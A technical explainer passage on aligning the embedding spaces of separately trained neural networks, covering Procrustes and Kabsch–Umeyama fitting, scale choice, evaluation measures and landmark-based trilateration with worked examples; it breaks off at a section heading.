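# Aligning the embedding spaces of different neural networks by rotation and point matching

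## Why two models give the same text different coordinates

An embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to an input such as a text or an image. Inputs with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so search engines and recommender systems can find related items by measuring distances. The length of the list is the dimension of the embedding space. Many text models use 768 dimensions, and some use more than two thousand.

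Two separately trained models usually give the same sentence two vectors with nothing in common entry by entry, although the distances among many sentences are often much alike in both. Embedding alignment makes use of that likeness. It looks for a map that carries the vectors of one model, the source space, into the space of another, the target space, so that the two vectors for the same input coincide. (The word "alignment" has no connection here with aligning AI to human aims.)

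This problem arises when services periodically retrain an embedding model on fresh data, because programs built on the old vectors cannot use the new ones (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *When Embedding Models Meet*). Switching models typically means embedding the whole archive again, which can run to billions of vectors (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*). It also matters for security. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has a stolen database of vectors but neither the texts nor the model that produced them.

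### Dot products, cosines and a small example

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For vectors of length one the two quantities are equal. Here are three texts in two invented models of dimension two, with every vector of length one:

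| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog barked" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| "The puppy howled" | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| "File your tax return" | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In model A, the dog and the puppy have cosine 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the dog and the tax return 0.28, and the puppy and the tax return 0. Model B is model A after a quarter turn, so it gives the same three values. Yet the cosine between the dog's vector in A and the dog's vector in B is 0, and B places the tax return where A places the puppy. Someone who looked up A's puppy vector in B's database would get the tax return.

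Real models behave similarly. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared the vectors that two word-embedding models, FastText and word2vec, assign to the same set of about 20,000 English words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01.

### Why training leaves the orientation open

A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Maystre and colleagues observe that the losses used to train embedding models usually depend only on dot products or distances between embeddings. An orthogonal matrix Q, one with QᵀQ = I, rotates or reflects vectors, and it changes no dot product:

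(Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv = u·v

Dot products determine distances, since the squared distance between u and v is u·u − 2u·v + v·v. Rotating or reflecting a whole set of embeddings doesn't change its loss.

Contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, is a concrete case. Take a batch of N images with vectors f₁ … f_N and their captions with vectors g₁ … g_N. The loss for image i is

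−log [ exp(fᵢ·gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a positive constant. The loss is low when the image has a larger dot product with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. (A second term does the same for each caption against all the images.) Multiply every image vector and every caption vector by the same Q and each term keeps its value. As Gupta and colleagues note, this freedom remains even when two models train on identical data. It is a large freedom: a rotation in 768 dimensions has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 independent parameters, and the loss determines none of them.

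The orientation in a given run depends on chance, mainly the random starting weights and the order of the data. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note that when the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussian draws, applying a fixed orthogonal matrix to a layer's activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Moschella and colleagues made the effect visible by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, on handwritten digits several times from scratch. With a two-number bottleneck, the distances between digits were approximately the same each time, but the coordinates differed. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the same random orientation in two consecutive runs of one word-embedding method on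 the same corpus.

Two models can give the same text similar coordinates if they start from the same pretrained model. The text models gte and e5 both start from BERT, an older pretrained language model. Jha and colleagues compared their vectors without any map and found a mean cosine of 0.68, and the nearest vector was essentially always the right counterpart. For gtr, which starts from a different pretrained model, T5, the cosine with e5 was 0.03 and retrieval was no better than chance. Presumably BERT's weights set an orientation that later training did not change. Aligning gte with e5 is therefore very weak evidence that a method works.

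### Classes of map

Aligning two embedding spaces requires choosing a class of maps to search. The classes below run from strictest to loosest, and each contains the ones above it. In the formulas, p is a point, t is a fixed vector (the shift), s is a positive number, and A is any invertible matrix.

| Class | Form | What it preserves | Example in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid motion | Rp + t, with R a rotation | Distances and handedness | (x, y) → (3 − y, x): a quarter turn and a shift |
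| Isometry | Qp + t, with Q orthogonal | Distances | (x, y) → (x, −y): a mirror image, which no rigid motion can produce |
| Similarity transformation | sQp + t | Angles and ratios of distances | (x, y) → (2x, 2y): every distance doubles, so this is no isometry |
| Affine map (linear when t = 0) | Ap + t | Straight lines and parallels | (x, y) → (2x, y): a square becomes a rectangle and a 45° angle shrinks to about 27° |
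| Nonlinear map | Any function | Nothing in general | (x, y) → (x, y + x²): a straight line becomes a parabola |

A looser class of maps always fits the given points at least as well, but it may distort the space where there are no points to constrain it. Gupta and colleagues tested this on pairs of image-and-text models. They fitted an orthogonal matrix, a general linear map and a small neural network to image vectors, then applied each map to the text vectors of the same models. The two looser maps gave higher cosines on the images, but the orthogonal matrix was best on the texts, which were not used in the fitting.

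Whether the true relation between two models is an orthogonal one is a separate matter, and the invariance of the loss does not guarantee it. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, examine word-embedding methods including word2vec and GloVe, which learn two matrices at once, U for contexts and V for words. The loss depends only on the product UV. For any invertible matrix C,

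(UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV

so the word vectors CV are exactly as good a solution as V. Here C may stretch the space as well as turn it, and a stretch changes the cosines between words. Two optimal solutions can then disagree about which words are similar. Carrington and colleagues show that the constraint VVᵀ = I shrinks the freedom back to orthogonal matrices. Contrastive models have a comparable safeguard, because they scale every embedding to length one. A linear map that keeps all those lengths at one has to be orthogonal, provided the data point in enough different directions, as Gupta and colleagues prove. In their experiments on photographs of pets, independently trained models of this type went from a cosine near zero to roughly 0.8–0.9 after a single orthogonal map with the means removed. That is a close fit, though it leaves a remainder that no rotation accounts for.

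### Three tasks that look alike

In the easiest setting, someone has run the same inputs through both models and recorded which vector belongs to which input. With these paired data, only the map between the two spaces is unknown. If the map must be orthogonal, a closed formula called the Procrustes fit gives the best one.

Matching starts with two lists of vectors for the same inputs, but the order of one list has been lost. The task is to find which vector in one list corresponds to which vector in the other. A matching algorithm can succeed without producing a map between the two spaces, and it gives no result for a vector whose counterpart is missing from the other list.

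In embedding translation, the two models have processed different inputs, so no vector has a counterpart in the other set, and the method must produce the vector that the target model would have given. Jha and colleagues trained their translator, vec2vec, on two sets of a million texts with no text in common. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, used two disjoint sets of about 26,000 sentences. The method can use only the shapes of the two clouds of points, and some shapes provide no information about how to align them. For example, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Embedding Multiple Single-Cell Omics Measurements*, remark that nobody could recover the relative orientation of two perfectly round Gaussian clouds.

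The confusion arises because researchers score translation with a matching test. They run held-out texts through both models, translate the source vectors, and check whether each translated vector is nearest to its true counterpart among several thousand candidates. The translator had no access to the candidates, although the results look like those of a matching method. Jha and colleagues did give the candidates to their comparison method, optimal transport, which pairs off two sets of points with the least total mismatch. This made the problem easier, but optimal transport's top-1 accuracy was still zero for models with different pretrained starting points.

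### Measures of success

Suppose n test inputs have source vectors uᵢ and target vectors vᵢ, and F is the map being tested. The mean cosine similarity is the average of cos(F(uᵢ), vᵢ). For the remaining measures, sort all n target vectors from closest to farthest from F(uᵢ), and let rᵢ be the rank of vᵢ. Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs with rᵢ = 1. Mean rank is the average of the rᵢ; it is 1 at best and about n/2 for random guessing.

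Liu and colleagues, who work on measurements of single cells, introduced the average fraction of samples closer than the true match, or FOSCTTM:

FOSCTTM = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − 1)/n

*Benchmarking multi-omics integration algorithms across single-cell RNA and ATAC data* computes FOSCTTM (the fraction of samples closer than the true match) from source to target and from target to source, then averages the two. A perfect map scores 0 and a random one 0.5. For four test inputs whose true counterparts rank 1, 1, 3 and 1, top-1 accuracy is 0.75, mean rank is 1.5 and FOSCTTM is 2/16 = 0.125.

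The measures detect different failures. Top-1 accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows, even if the map stays the same, whereas FOSCTTM does not depend on the length of the list. A few very bad matches can greatly increase mean rank. From gte to e5, vec2vec reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 with a mean rank of 5.19, so the correct matches for the 1% of texts it missed must have ranked hundreds of places down on average. Retrieval can still be far from usable when FOSCTTM is low. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, report 0.154 for GeoWarP, their method for aligning images with captions without any pairs, and 0.0006 for a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. In a list of 10,000 captions, an average of about 1,540 wrong ones would rank ahead of the right one with GeoWarP, compared with about six with CLIP.

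### How a shared component inflates the cosine

Mean cosine is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because adding the same vector to every embedding can change the cosines between them without changing the distances. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have cosine 0.995.

Embedding models often have such a shift. Suppose every vector has length one and consists of a common part m, of length a, plus an individual part perpendicular to m. If the individual parts of two texts are unrelated, the cosine between the texts is about a². A map that returns m for every input cannot distinguish between texts, yet its mean cosine with the target vectors is a, which is higher than a². For a = 0.9, the two cosines are 0.81 and 0.90.

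In real models, the part that all vectors share is large. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) found a median cosine of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs of documents in a collection of transportation research papers. The median fell to −0.010 after the mean and the strongest remaining direction were removed and each coordinate was rescaled. Dar found that the mean vector accounts for roughly 30 to 70% of a vector's length in five common text models.

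Because of this, a mean cosine reported without a retrieval measure is close to uninformative for such models, as the results of Jha and colleagues show. With e5 as the target, the optimal-transport baseline had a mean cosine of 0.83 or 0.84 from all five source models they tried. It ranked the true counterpart first from gte and stella, which share e5's starting point, but its mean rank from the other three was between about 3,570 and 3,890 out of 8,192, not far from the 4,096 expected by chance. From gtr to e5, vec2vec also had a cosine of 0.83, but with a top-1 accuracy of 0.84. From CLIP to gte, the baseline had a higher cosine than vec2vec (0.85 against 0.75) but a much worse mean rank (4,026 against 2,679).

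Cosine similarity itself is part of the problem, even within a single model. Parupudi (2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen models in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. Cosine worked best when the variance was spread evenly across the directions of the space. When a few directions dominated, measures based on the ranking of coordinates or on absolute differences did better, by about twenty percent on average.

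### Centring, normalising and CKA

The usual remedy is to prepare each space separately before looking for a map. Centring subtracts the mean of the vectors, and normalising divides each result by its length:

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ,  x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / ‖xᵢ − μ‖

Centring removes the shift and normalising removes the difference in scale, which leaves an orthogonal matrix as the main unknown. After both steps, Dar's method had a mean cosine of only 0.49 from gtr to e5, but a top-1 accuracy of 0.98. The accuracy can be compared with vec2vec's, but the cosine cannot be compared with vec2vec's 0.83, because Dar's was measured on centred vectors and vec2vec's on raw ones. Gupta and colleagues add the target mean back after the rotation to return to the raw target space. They also found that centring mostly changed the cosine and hardly affected whether a vector landed in the right class.

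Centring unpaired data assumes that the two samples have similar content, since the two means come from different inputs. If one sample is mostly medical and the other mostly sport, subtracting the means removes different information from each. More aggressive cleaning does not necessarily help. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested full whitening, which rescales the space until every direction has equal variance, and found that it hurt every model tested. Kornblith and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, so the relative variances of the directions carry information.

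The same reasoning lies behind centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed as a way to compare two spaces without fitting a map. Put the centred embeddings of the same n inputs in the rows of two matrices X and Y. The Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ hold the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each space. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables when each is read as one long vector:

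CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both tables have n rows and n columns, so the spaces may differ in dimension. Rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale leave the score alone, and a stretch in one direction generally changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way. They prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map would give the same result for any two full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and so could not distinguish them.

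CKA needs paired inputs, so it cannot find an unknown match, but it can indicate whether searching for one is worth attempting. Across the vision and language models that Schnaus and colleagues tested, higher scores on measures such as CKA strongly predicted better alignment without pairs.

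## Fitting a rotation, shift and scale to known pairs

Given paired data, put the source vectors of n inputs in the rows of a matrix X, and the target vectors of the same inputs, in the same order, in the rows of Y. Both matrices then have n rows and d columns, where d is the dimension, for now the same in both spaces. The aim is to find the orthogonal matrix Q, the scale s and the shift t that minimise the total squared error

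E = Σᵢ ‖s xᵢQ + t − yᵢ‖²

The vectors here are rows, so Q multiplies them on the right. The table of map classes above uses column vectors, for which the same map would use the transpose of Q.

The rotation, shift and scale each have an exact formula, so the fit needs no starting guess, tuning or repeated passes over the data.

### The shift carries one mean onto the other

Let x̄ and ȳ be the means of the two sets, and write x′ᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ and y′ᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ for the centred vectors. Substituting these into E gives

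E = Σᵢ ‖s x′ᵢQ − y′ᵢ‖² + n ‖s x̄Q + t − ȳ‖²

The cross terms vanish because centred vectors sum to zero. The shift appears only in the second part, which is zero when

t = ȳ − s x̄Q

The best map always sends the source mean to the target mean, whatever the rotation and scale. Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019) prove this for rigid motions in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*. If a motion sends the source mean to some other point, adding a shift that moves that point to the target mean lowers the squared error by n times the squared distance between the two.

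In practice one centres both sets, fits the rotation and scale, and maps a new vector x to s(x − x̄)Q + ȳ. *Rotate2Think* (2026), which applies an orthogonal map to a language model's vectors to improve its reasoning, uses this formula with s = 1. From here on, X and Y are the centred matrices.

### From squared error to a trace

Leave the scale at 1 for the moment. The trace of a square matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. Expanding the error gives

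‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖XQ‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so ‖XQ‖ = ‖X‖, and only the last term depends on Q. That trace is the sum of the dot products between each transformed source vector and its target. Minimising the squared error therefore means maximising this sum.

This term depends on the data only through the d × d matrix M = XᵀY, whose size is the same for any number of pairs.

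The singular value decomposition writes M as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. The diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d are the singular values, and none of them is negative. (Σ without a subscript is this matrix, not a sum.) Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change the trace, so

tr(QᵀM) = tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUΣ) = tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀQᵀU

Since Σ is diagonal, tr(ZΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + … + z_ddσ_d. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself. Its columns have length one, which means that no entry can exceed 1. The trace is therefore at most σ₁ + … + σ_d, and Z = I reaches that limit. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I for Q gives the Procrustes fit:

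Q = UVᵀ

The error that remains is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(Σ).

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the source space, and the columns of V are the matching directions in the target space. The two sets vary together most strongly along the first pair of directions, and each singular value measures that strength for its pair. Q maps each column of U onto the matching column of V, regardless of the singular values. If every singular value is positive, no other orthogonal matrix fits the known pairs as well. If any singular value is zero, as happens when there are too few known pairs, part of Q is undetermined.

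Papers differ in where they put the transpose. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) uses the row convention adopted here, while *Rotate2Think* decomposes YᵀX and obtains the transposed matrix, which acts on columns. Mixing the two conventions rotates every vector the wrong way, and the error on the fitted pairs will show this immediately.

Fitting an unrestricted matrix by ordinary least squares and then taking the nearest orthogonal matrix can give a different result from Q. The least-squares matrix is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, while Q is the orthogonal matrix nearest to XᵀY. The extra factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ generally changes the result unless the fit is perfect or the source vectors vary equally in all directions. *Measurement of rotations and strains from coordinates* (Diamond, 2006) describes a method for molecules that splits an unrestricted fit into a rotation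 and a strain, and notes that this rotation alone does not give the best superposition.

### Excluding reflections

UVᵀ can be a rotation or a reflection. Its determinant is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The difference matters in chemistry, because a molecule and its mirror image can be different substances, and laying one over the other by reflection would hide that. To keep the fit to rotations, compute det(UVᵀ). If it is −1, use

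Q = UDVᵀ, with D = diag(1, …, 1, −1)

*Procrustes Analysis with Deformations* (2022) makes the last entry of D the determinant itself, so that one formula covers both cases.

The correction reverses the direction that belongs to the smallest singular value. Lawrence and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest choice. When det(UVᵀ) = −1, a rotation Q makes the determinant of Z equal to −1, and every orthogonal matrix with that determinant reverses some direction: there is a vector w of length one with Zw = −w. The trace then falls short of σ₁ + … + σ_d by at least twice

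w₁²σ₁ + … + w_d²σ_d

The weights w₁², …, w_d² sum to 1, so this is a weighted average of the singular values and is at least σ_d. The trace therefore falls by at least 2σ_d, and choosing D makes it fall by exactly that amount. At a scale of 1, excluding the reflection raises the squared error by 4σ_d.

There is usually no reason to exclude reflections when aligning embedding spaces, because neither the training loss nor a symmetric random initialization makes one handedness more likely. A fit restricted to rotations would therefore have the wrong handedness about half the time. In hundreds of dimensions this may add little error, because the smallest singular value is often close to zero.

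### The least-squares scale

With the scale back in, the error is

‖sXQ − Y‖² = s²‖X‖² − 2s tr(QᵀM) + ‖Y‖²

For any positive s, the best Q is still the one with the largest trace, so one can find the rotation first and the scale afterwards. What remains is a parabola in s, and its lowest point is at

s = tr(Σ) / ‖X‖²

If the fit excludes reflections, tr(ΣD) replaces tr(Σ). Shinji Umeyama derived this scale, together with the rotation and the shift, for any dimension in a 1991 paper, according to a set of notes on it titled *Fixing the Reflection Problem in SVD-Based Alignment*. The smallest possible error is ‖Y‖² − tr(Σ)²/‖X‖², again with tr(ΣD) in place of tr(Σ) if reflections are excluded.

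### A worked example

Take three source points and their targets in the plane:

| Source | Target | Target after centring |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−4, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | (7, −1) | (4, −2) |

The source points already have mean (0, 0). The target mean is (9/3, 3/3) = (3, 1), and subtracting it gives the last column.

Each entry of M = XᵀY multiplies one source coordinate by one target coordinate and adds up over the three pairs. The top left entry, for example, is 1 × 0 + 0 × (−4) + (−1) × 4 = −4. The whole matrix, with a semicolon between its rows, is

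M = [−4, 4; −16, 4]

Rounded to three decimals, its decomposition is

U = [0.290, 0.957; 0.957, −0.290], Σ = diag(17.211, 2.789), Vᵀ = [−0.957, 0.290; 0.290, 0.957]

Multiplying U by Vᵀ gives

Q = [0, 1; −1, 0]

Its determinant is 0 × 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, so it is a rotation and needs no correction. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise.

The singular values add up to 20, and ‖X‖² = 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, so the scale is 20/10 = 2. The source mean is zero, so the shift is simply the target mean, (3, 1). The complete map is

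(x, y) → (3 − 2y, 1 + 2x)

The fitted map sends (1, 0) to (3, 3), (0, 2) to (−1, 1) and (−1, −2) to (7, −1), matching the targets exactly. The error formula also gives zero, since ‖Y‖² = 4 + 16 + 20 = 40 and 40 − 20²/10 = 0.

A mirrored target shows the effect of the sign correction. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate of each centred target gives (0, 2), (4, 0) and (−4, −2). Now UVᵀ = [0, 1; 1, 0], which swaps the two coordinates. This matrix has determinant −1 and fits perfectly with a scale of 2. If only rotations are allowed, the trace drops from 20 to 17.211 − 2.789 = 14.422. The best rotation is then about 56° clockwise, the scale falls to 1.44, and an error of 19.2 out of 40 remains. The error is this large because the correction reverses one of only two dimensions.

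### Why the scale shrinks under noise

The scale came out as exactly 2 because the fit was perfect. With noisy pairs, the least-squares scale makes the moved set smaller than the target set. To see why, define

ρ = tr(Σ) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

This is the cosine between XQ and Y when each matrix counts as one long vector. It is at most 1 and equals 1 only for a perfect fit. The scale is then

s = ρ ‖Y‖/‖X‖

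so the moved set has norm s‖X‖ = ρ‖Y‖. Fitting in the other direction, from Y to X, gives ρ‖X‖/‖Y‖. The product of the two scales is ρ². They would be reciprocals only if ρ were 1.

Noise in the source vectors increases ‖X‖² but on average adds nothing to their dot products with the targets, so the formula divides the same trace by a larger number and gives a smaller scale. Noise in the target vectors leaves the forward scale roughly unchanged but shrinks the backward one. With few pairs, Q also fits some of the noise, which raises tr(Σ) and hides part of the shrinkage. As in any regression, least squares keeps predictions closer to the mean when the inputs predict the targets less well.

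A second example has the same norms as the first, ‖X‖² = 10 and ‖Y‖² = 40, but a worse fit. The source points are (±1, 0) and (0, ±2), and the corresponding targets are (±4, 0) and (0, ±2). M is diag(8, 8), so Q is the identity and tr(Σ) = 16. The forward scale is 16/10 = 1.6, and the backward scale is 16/40 = 0.4, whose reciprocal is 2.5.

Horn (1987), in *Closed-form solution of absolute orientation using unit quaternions*, proposes a third choice, the ratio of the two norms:

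s = ‖Y‖ / ‖X‖

In the example, this ratio is √(40/10) = 2, the geometric mean of 1.6 and 2.5. Horn, who was working on aerial photographs and robot cameras, wanted the left-to-right fit to be the exact inverse of the right-to-left fit. The ratio has this property because it comes from an error measure that splits the change of scale equally between the two sets. In the target space, the ratio gives a slightly worse fit, with a squared error of 16.0 in the example, compared with 14.4 for the least-squares scale. The rotation is the same whichever scale is used. Horn recommends the ratio when both sets have similar errors, and accepts the one-sided scale when one set is much more precise.

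The ratio of norms also doesn't depend on Q or on the pairing, so one can compute it from two unpaired samples if their contents are similar enough for the spreads to be comparable.

When the vectors have length one and are not centred, the least-squares scale is the mean cosine between the rotated vectors and their targets. ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² both equal n, so the ratio of norms is 1. A fitted scale of 0.8 therefore means that the mean cosine is 0.8, not that one space is smaller than the other.

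Once the vectors are centred, the choice of scale affects a search by distance but not a search by cosine similarity. The squared distance from a moved vector sxQ to a candidate y is s²‖x‖² − 2s(xQ)·y + ‖y‖². When s is too small, the candidate's length counts for more relative to the dot product, so candidates near the mean rank higher whether or not they are related to the input.

The three scales are easy to confuse. The web tutorial *Aligning point patterns with Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm* aligns seven stars of one Dipper constellation with seven of the other and reports a scale of 1.46, but its formula gives the reciprocal of the scale for the opposite direction. For the same coordinates, the least-squares scale is about 1.35 and the ratio of norms is about 1.40.

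### From factor analysis to word embeddings

The Procrustes problem is named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. It arose in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying factors. The orientation of those factors is arbitrary, much like that of an embedding space. Bert Green published a solution for matrices of full rank in 1952, and Peter Schönemann removed that condition in 1966.

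Researchers in other fields then solved the problem again. *The quaternion-based spatial-coordinate and orientation-frame alignment problems* (2020) traces the problem through spacecraft navigation, crystallography and machine vision. According to the paper, researchers in at least three separate literatures independently discovered a solution based on quaternions, which represent rotations with four numbers. Quaternions do not extend to hundreds of dimensions, so work on embeddings adopted the solution that uses the singular value decomposition.

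Crystallographers usually credit that version to Wolfgang Kabsch, who published it in 1976 and 1978, although Diamond describes Kabsch's derivation as a constrained minimisation with Lagrange multipliers. In the late 1980s, machine-vision methods based on matrix decompositions could still return a reflection instead of a rotation when the data were badly corrupted. Umeyama's 1991 paper fixed this, and Lawrence and colleagues call the result the Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm.

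In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took word vectors trained separately on different languages and fitted an unrestricted linear map to words with known translations. They could then translate other words by mapping their vectors into the other language's space and finding the nearest neighbours there. Later work required the map to be orthogonal, which preserves distances but leaves less freedom to fit the known translations. Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018), in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment*, credit Smith and colleagues (2017) with rederiving the Procrustes solution and using it to translate between English and Italian.

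Dev and colleagues ran a similar test on English and Spanish, with vectors from two embedding methods, GloVe and FastText. They fitted the map on 5,000 frequent English words and their translations, and tested it on the next 1,000. Before alignment, no test word had its translation among its ten nearest neighbours. Afterwards, the translation was the nearest neighbour for 31% of the words, among the nearest five for 69% and among the nearest ten for 75%. The 31% figure understates the quality of the map because the candidates included words of both languages, so related English words could rank ahead of the translation. Among the fitted words, for example, the nearest neighbours of "woman" were "her", "girl" and then "mujer", the Spanish for "woman".

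They also aligned Spanish and French without using any Spanish–French pairs, by mapping both onto English. Top-1 accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 31.2% for a direct fit with the same number of known words. One well-documented language can therefore link languages that have no dictionary between them.

### Scaling and cosine similarity in practice

Dev and colleagues also measured what each part of the map contributes. They trained GloVe and word2vec on the same English Wikipedia text, kept the 300-dimensional vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words, and mapped the word2vec vectors into the GloVe space. To check the procedure, they first rotated, shifted and rescaled a copy of the GloVe vectors. The fit recovered the original vectors with an error of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

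For the real comparison they used two kinds of test. In a similarity test, the cosine between one word's GloVe vector and another word's moved word2vec vector should rank pairs of words as people do; the score is a rank correlation. In an analogy test, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman", computed in one space, should land near "queen" in the other. These are some of their scores:

| Map | WordSim-353 (similarity) | SimLex-999 (similarity) | Syntactic analogies | Semantic analogies |
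|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.0001 |
| Rotation | 0.624 | 0.278 | 0.501 | 0.624 |
| Rotation and scale | 0.624 | 0.278 | 0.525 | 0.656 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.611 | 0.269 | 0.517 | 0.633 |
| Rotation, scale and shift | 0.652 | 0.314 | 0.528 | 0.697 |
| Rotation, vectors normalised first | 0.604 | 0.261 | 0.493 | 0.604 |
| Rotation, pairs weighted by length | 0.657 | 0.314 | 0.535 | 0.702 |

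The rotation accounted for most of the improvement. On WordSim-353 it raised the score from almost zero to 0.624, about the same as GloVe achieves on its own (0.623). Adding only scaling did not change the similarity scores, since cosines ignore length, but it improved the analogy scores, which depend on adding and subtracting vectors from different spaces. Adding only a shift slightly lowered the similarity scores and slightly raised the analogy scores. Using all three did better than any smaller combination. Oddly, scaling improved the cosine-based score once the shift was included. Multiplying centred vectors by a constant cannot change their cosines, so presumably the target mean was added back after the scaling.

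Dev and colleagues strongly recommend scaling when the two embeddings come from different methods, but consider it debatable when they come from the same method. Their fitted scales also show the asymmetry derived above. The scale is about 3 from GloVe to word2vec and about 0.25 in the other direction, rather than the reciprocal of about 0.33.

More surprisingly, normalising all vectors to length one before fitting gave the lowest scores of any map in the table. The Procrustes fit maximises the total dot product, which for vectors of length one is the total cosine, so normalising first would seem to suit a search by cosine. Dev and colleagues' explanation is that long vectors tend to belong to common words, which the model has learned from more data and placed more reliably. In the GloVe vectors, "man", with about a million occurrences, has length 8.6, and "haymaker", with 705, has length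 4.1. Longer vectors count for more in the fit, and normalising removes this difference, so rare, badly placed words count as much as common ones.

Two further results support this explanation. Weighting the pairs even more heavily by length improved all the scores. (Each pair's weight simply multiplies its contribution to the means and to M.) And when Dev and colleagues fitted the rotation on only the 10,000 most frequent words, normalising first, which had previously hurt the scores, gave better scores on five of their six tests and tied on the sixth.

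Some models already return vectors of length one, so their raw output lacks this signal. Centring makes the lengths differ again, but each length is then a distance from the mean, and the word-frequency results give no reason to think that vectors far from the mean are more reliable. Deciding whether to normalise again after centring therefore requires a test on held-out pairs.

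## Landmarks and simplices: what fixes a map and what leaves it ambiguous

The Procrustes formula returns an orthogonal matrix even from a single known pair, so it does not show how many pairs are needed to determine the map. A landmark is a point whose position is known in both spaces, such as a text that has been run through both models. A simplex is a set of d + 1 points in d dimensions that do not all lie in a flat (a line, a plane or its equivalent) of lower dimension. The corners of a triangle form a simplex in the plane, and those of a tetrahedron form one in ordinary space. If two spaces differ by an isometry, landmarks that form a simplex determine that isometry completely.

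### Locating a point by its distances

An isometry preserves distances, so the image of a point lies as far from the images of the landmarks as the point lies from the landmarks themselves. Only one position meets this condition. Let w₀, …, w_d be the images of the landmarks and r₀, …, r_d the point's distances from the landmarks. The image y then satisfies

‖y − wᵢ‖² = rᵢ², for i = 0, …, d

Every one of these equations contains the term y·y. Subtracting the equation for w₀ from each of the others removes it:

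2(wᵢ − w₀)·y = ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖w₀‖² − rᵢ² + r₀², for i = 1, …, d

This leaves d linear equations in d unknowns. The vectors wᵢ − w₀ are linearly independent because the simplex is not flat, so the equations have exactly one solution. The same holds for every point, so two isometries that agree on the d + 1 landmarks agree everywhere.

Landmarks at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. A point whose squared distances from them are 5, 13 and 2 satisfies 8x = 16 − 13 + 5 and 6y = 9 − 2 + 5, so it lies at (1, 2). Without the third landmark, its mirror image (1, −2) would fit equally well. In d dimensions, d landmarks in general position leave the same mirror-image ambiguity, and one more landmark outside their hyperplane removes it.

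Surveyors and engineers call this procedure trilateration. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* analyses a version that accepts any number of landmarks and solves the equations by least squares. Errors in the distances cause larger errors in the position when the landmarks have little spread in some direction. If the third landmark above were at (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 3), an error of 0.3 in its squared distance would move the computed point by 1.5 instead of 0.05. The paper shows that as the number of randomly chosen landmarks grows, their smallest spread in any direction is very likely to be at least half that of the whole data set, so random choice is usually safe. But embeddings may themselves vary very little in some directions, and random choice does not help there.

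### Scale from two corresponding simplices

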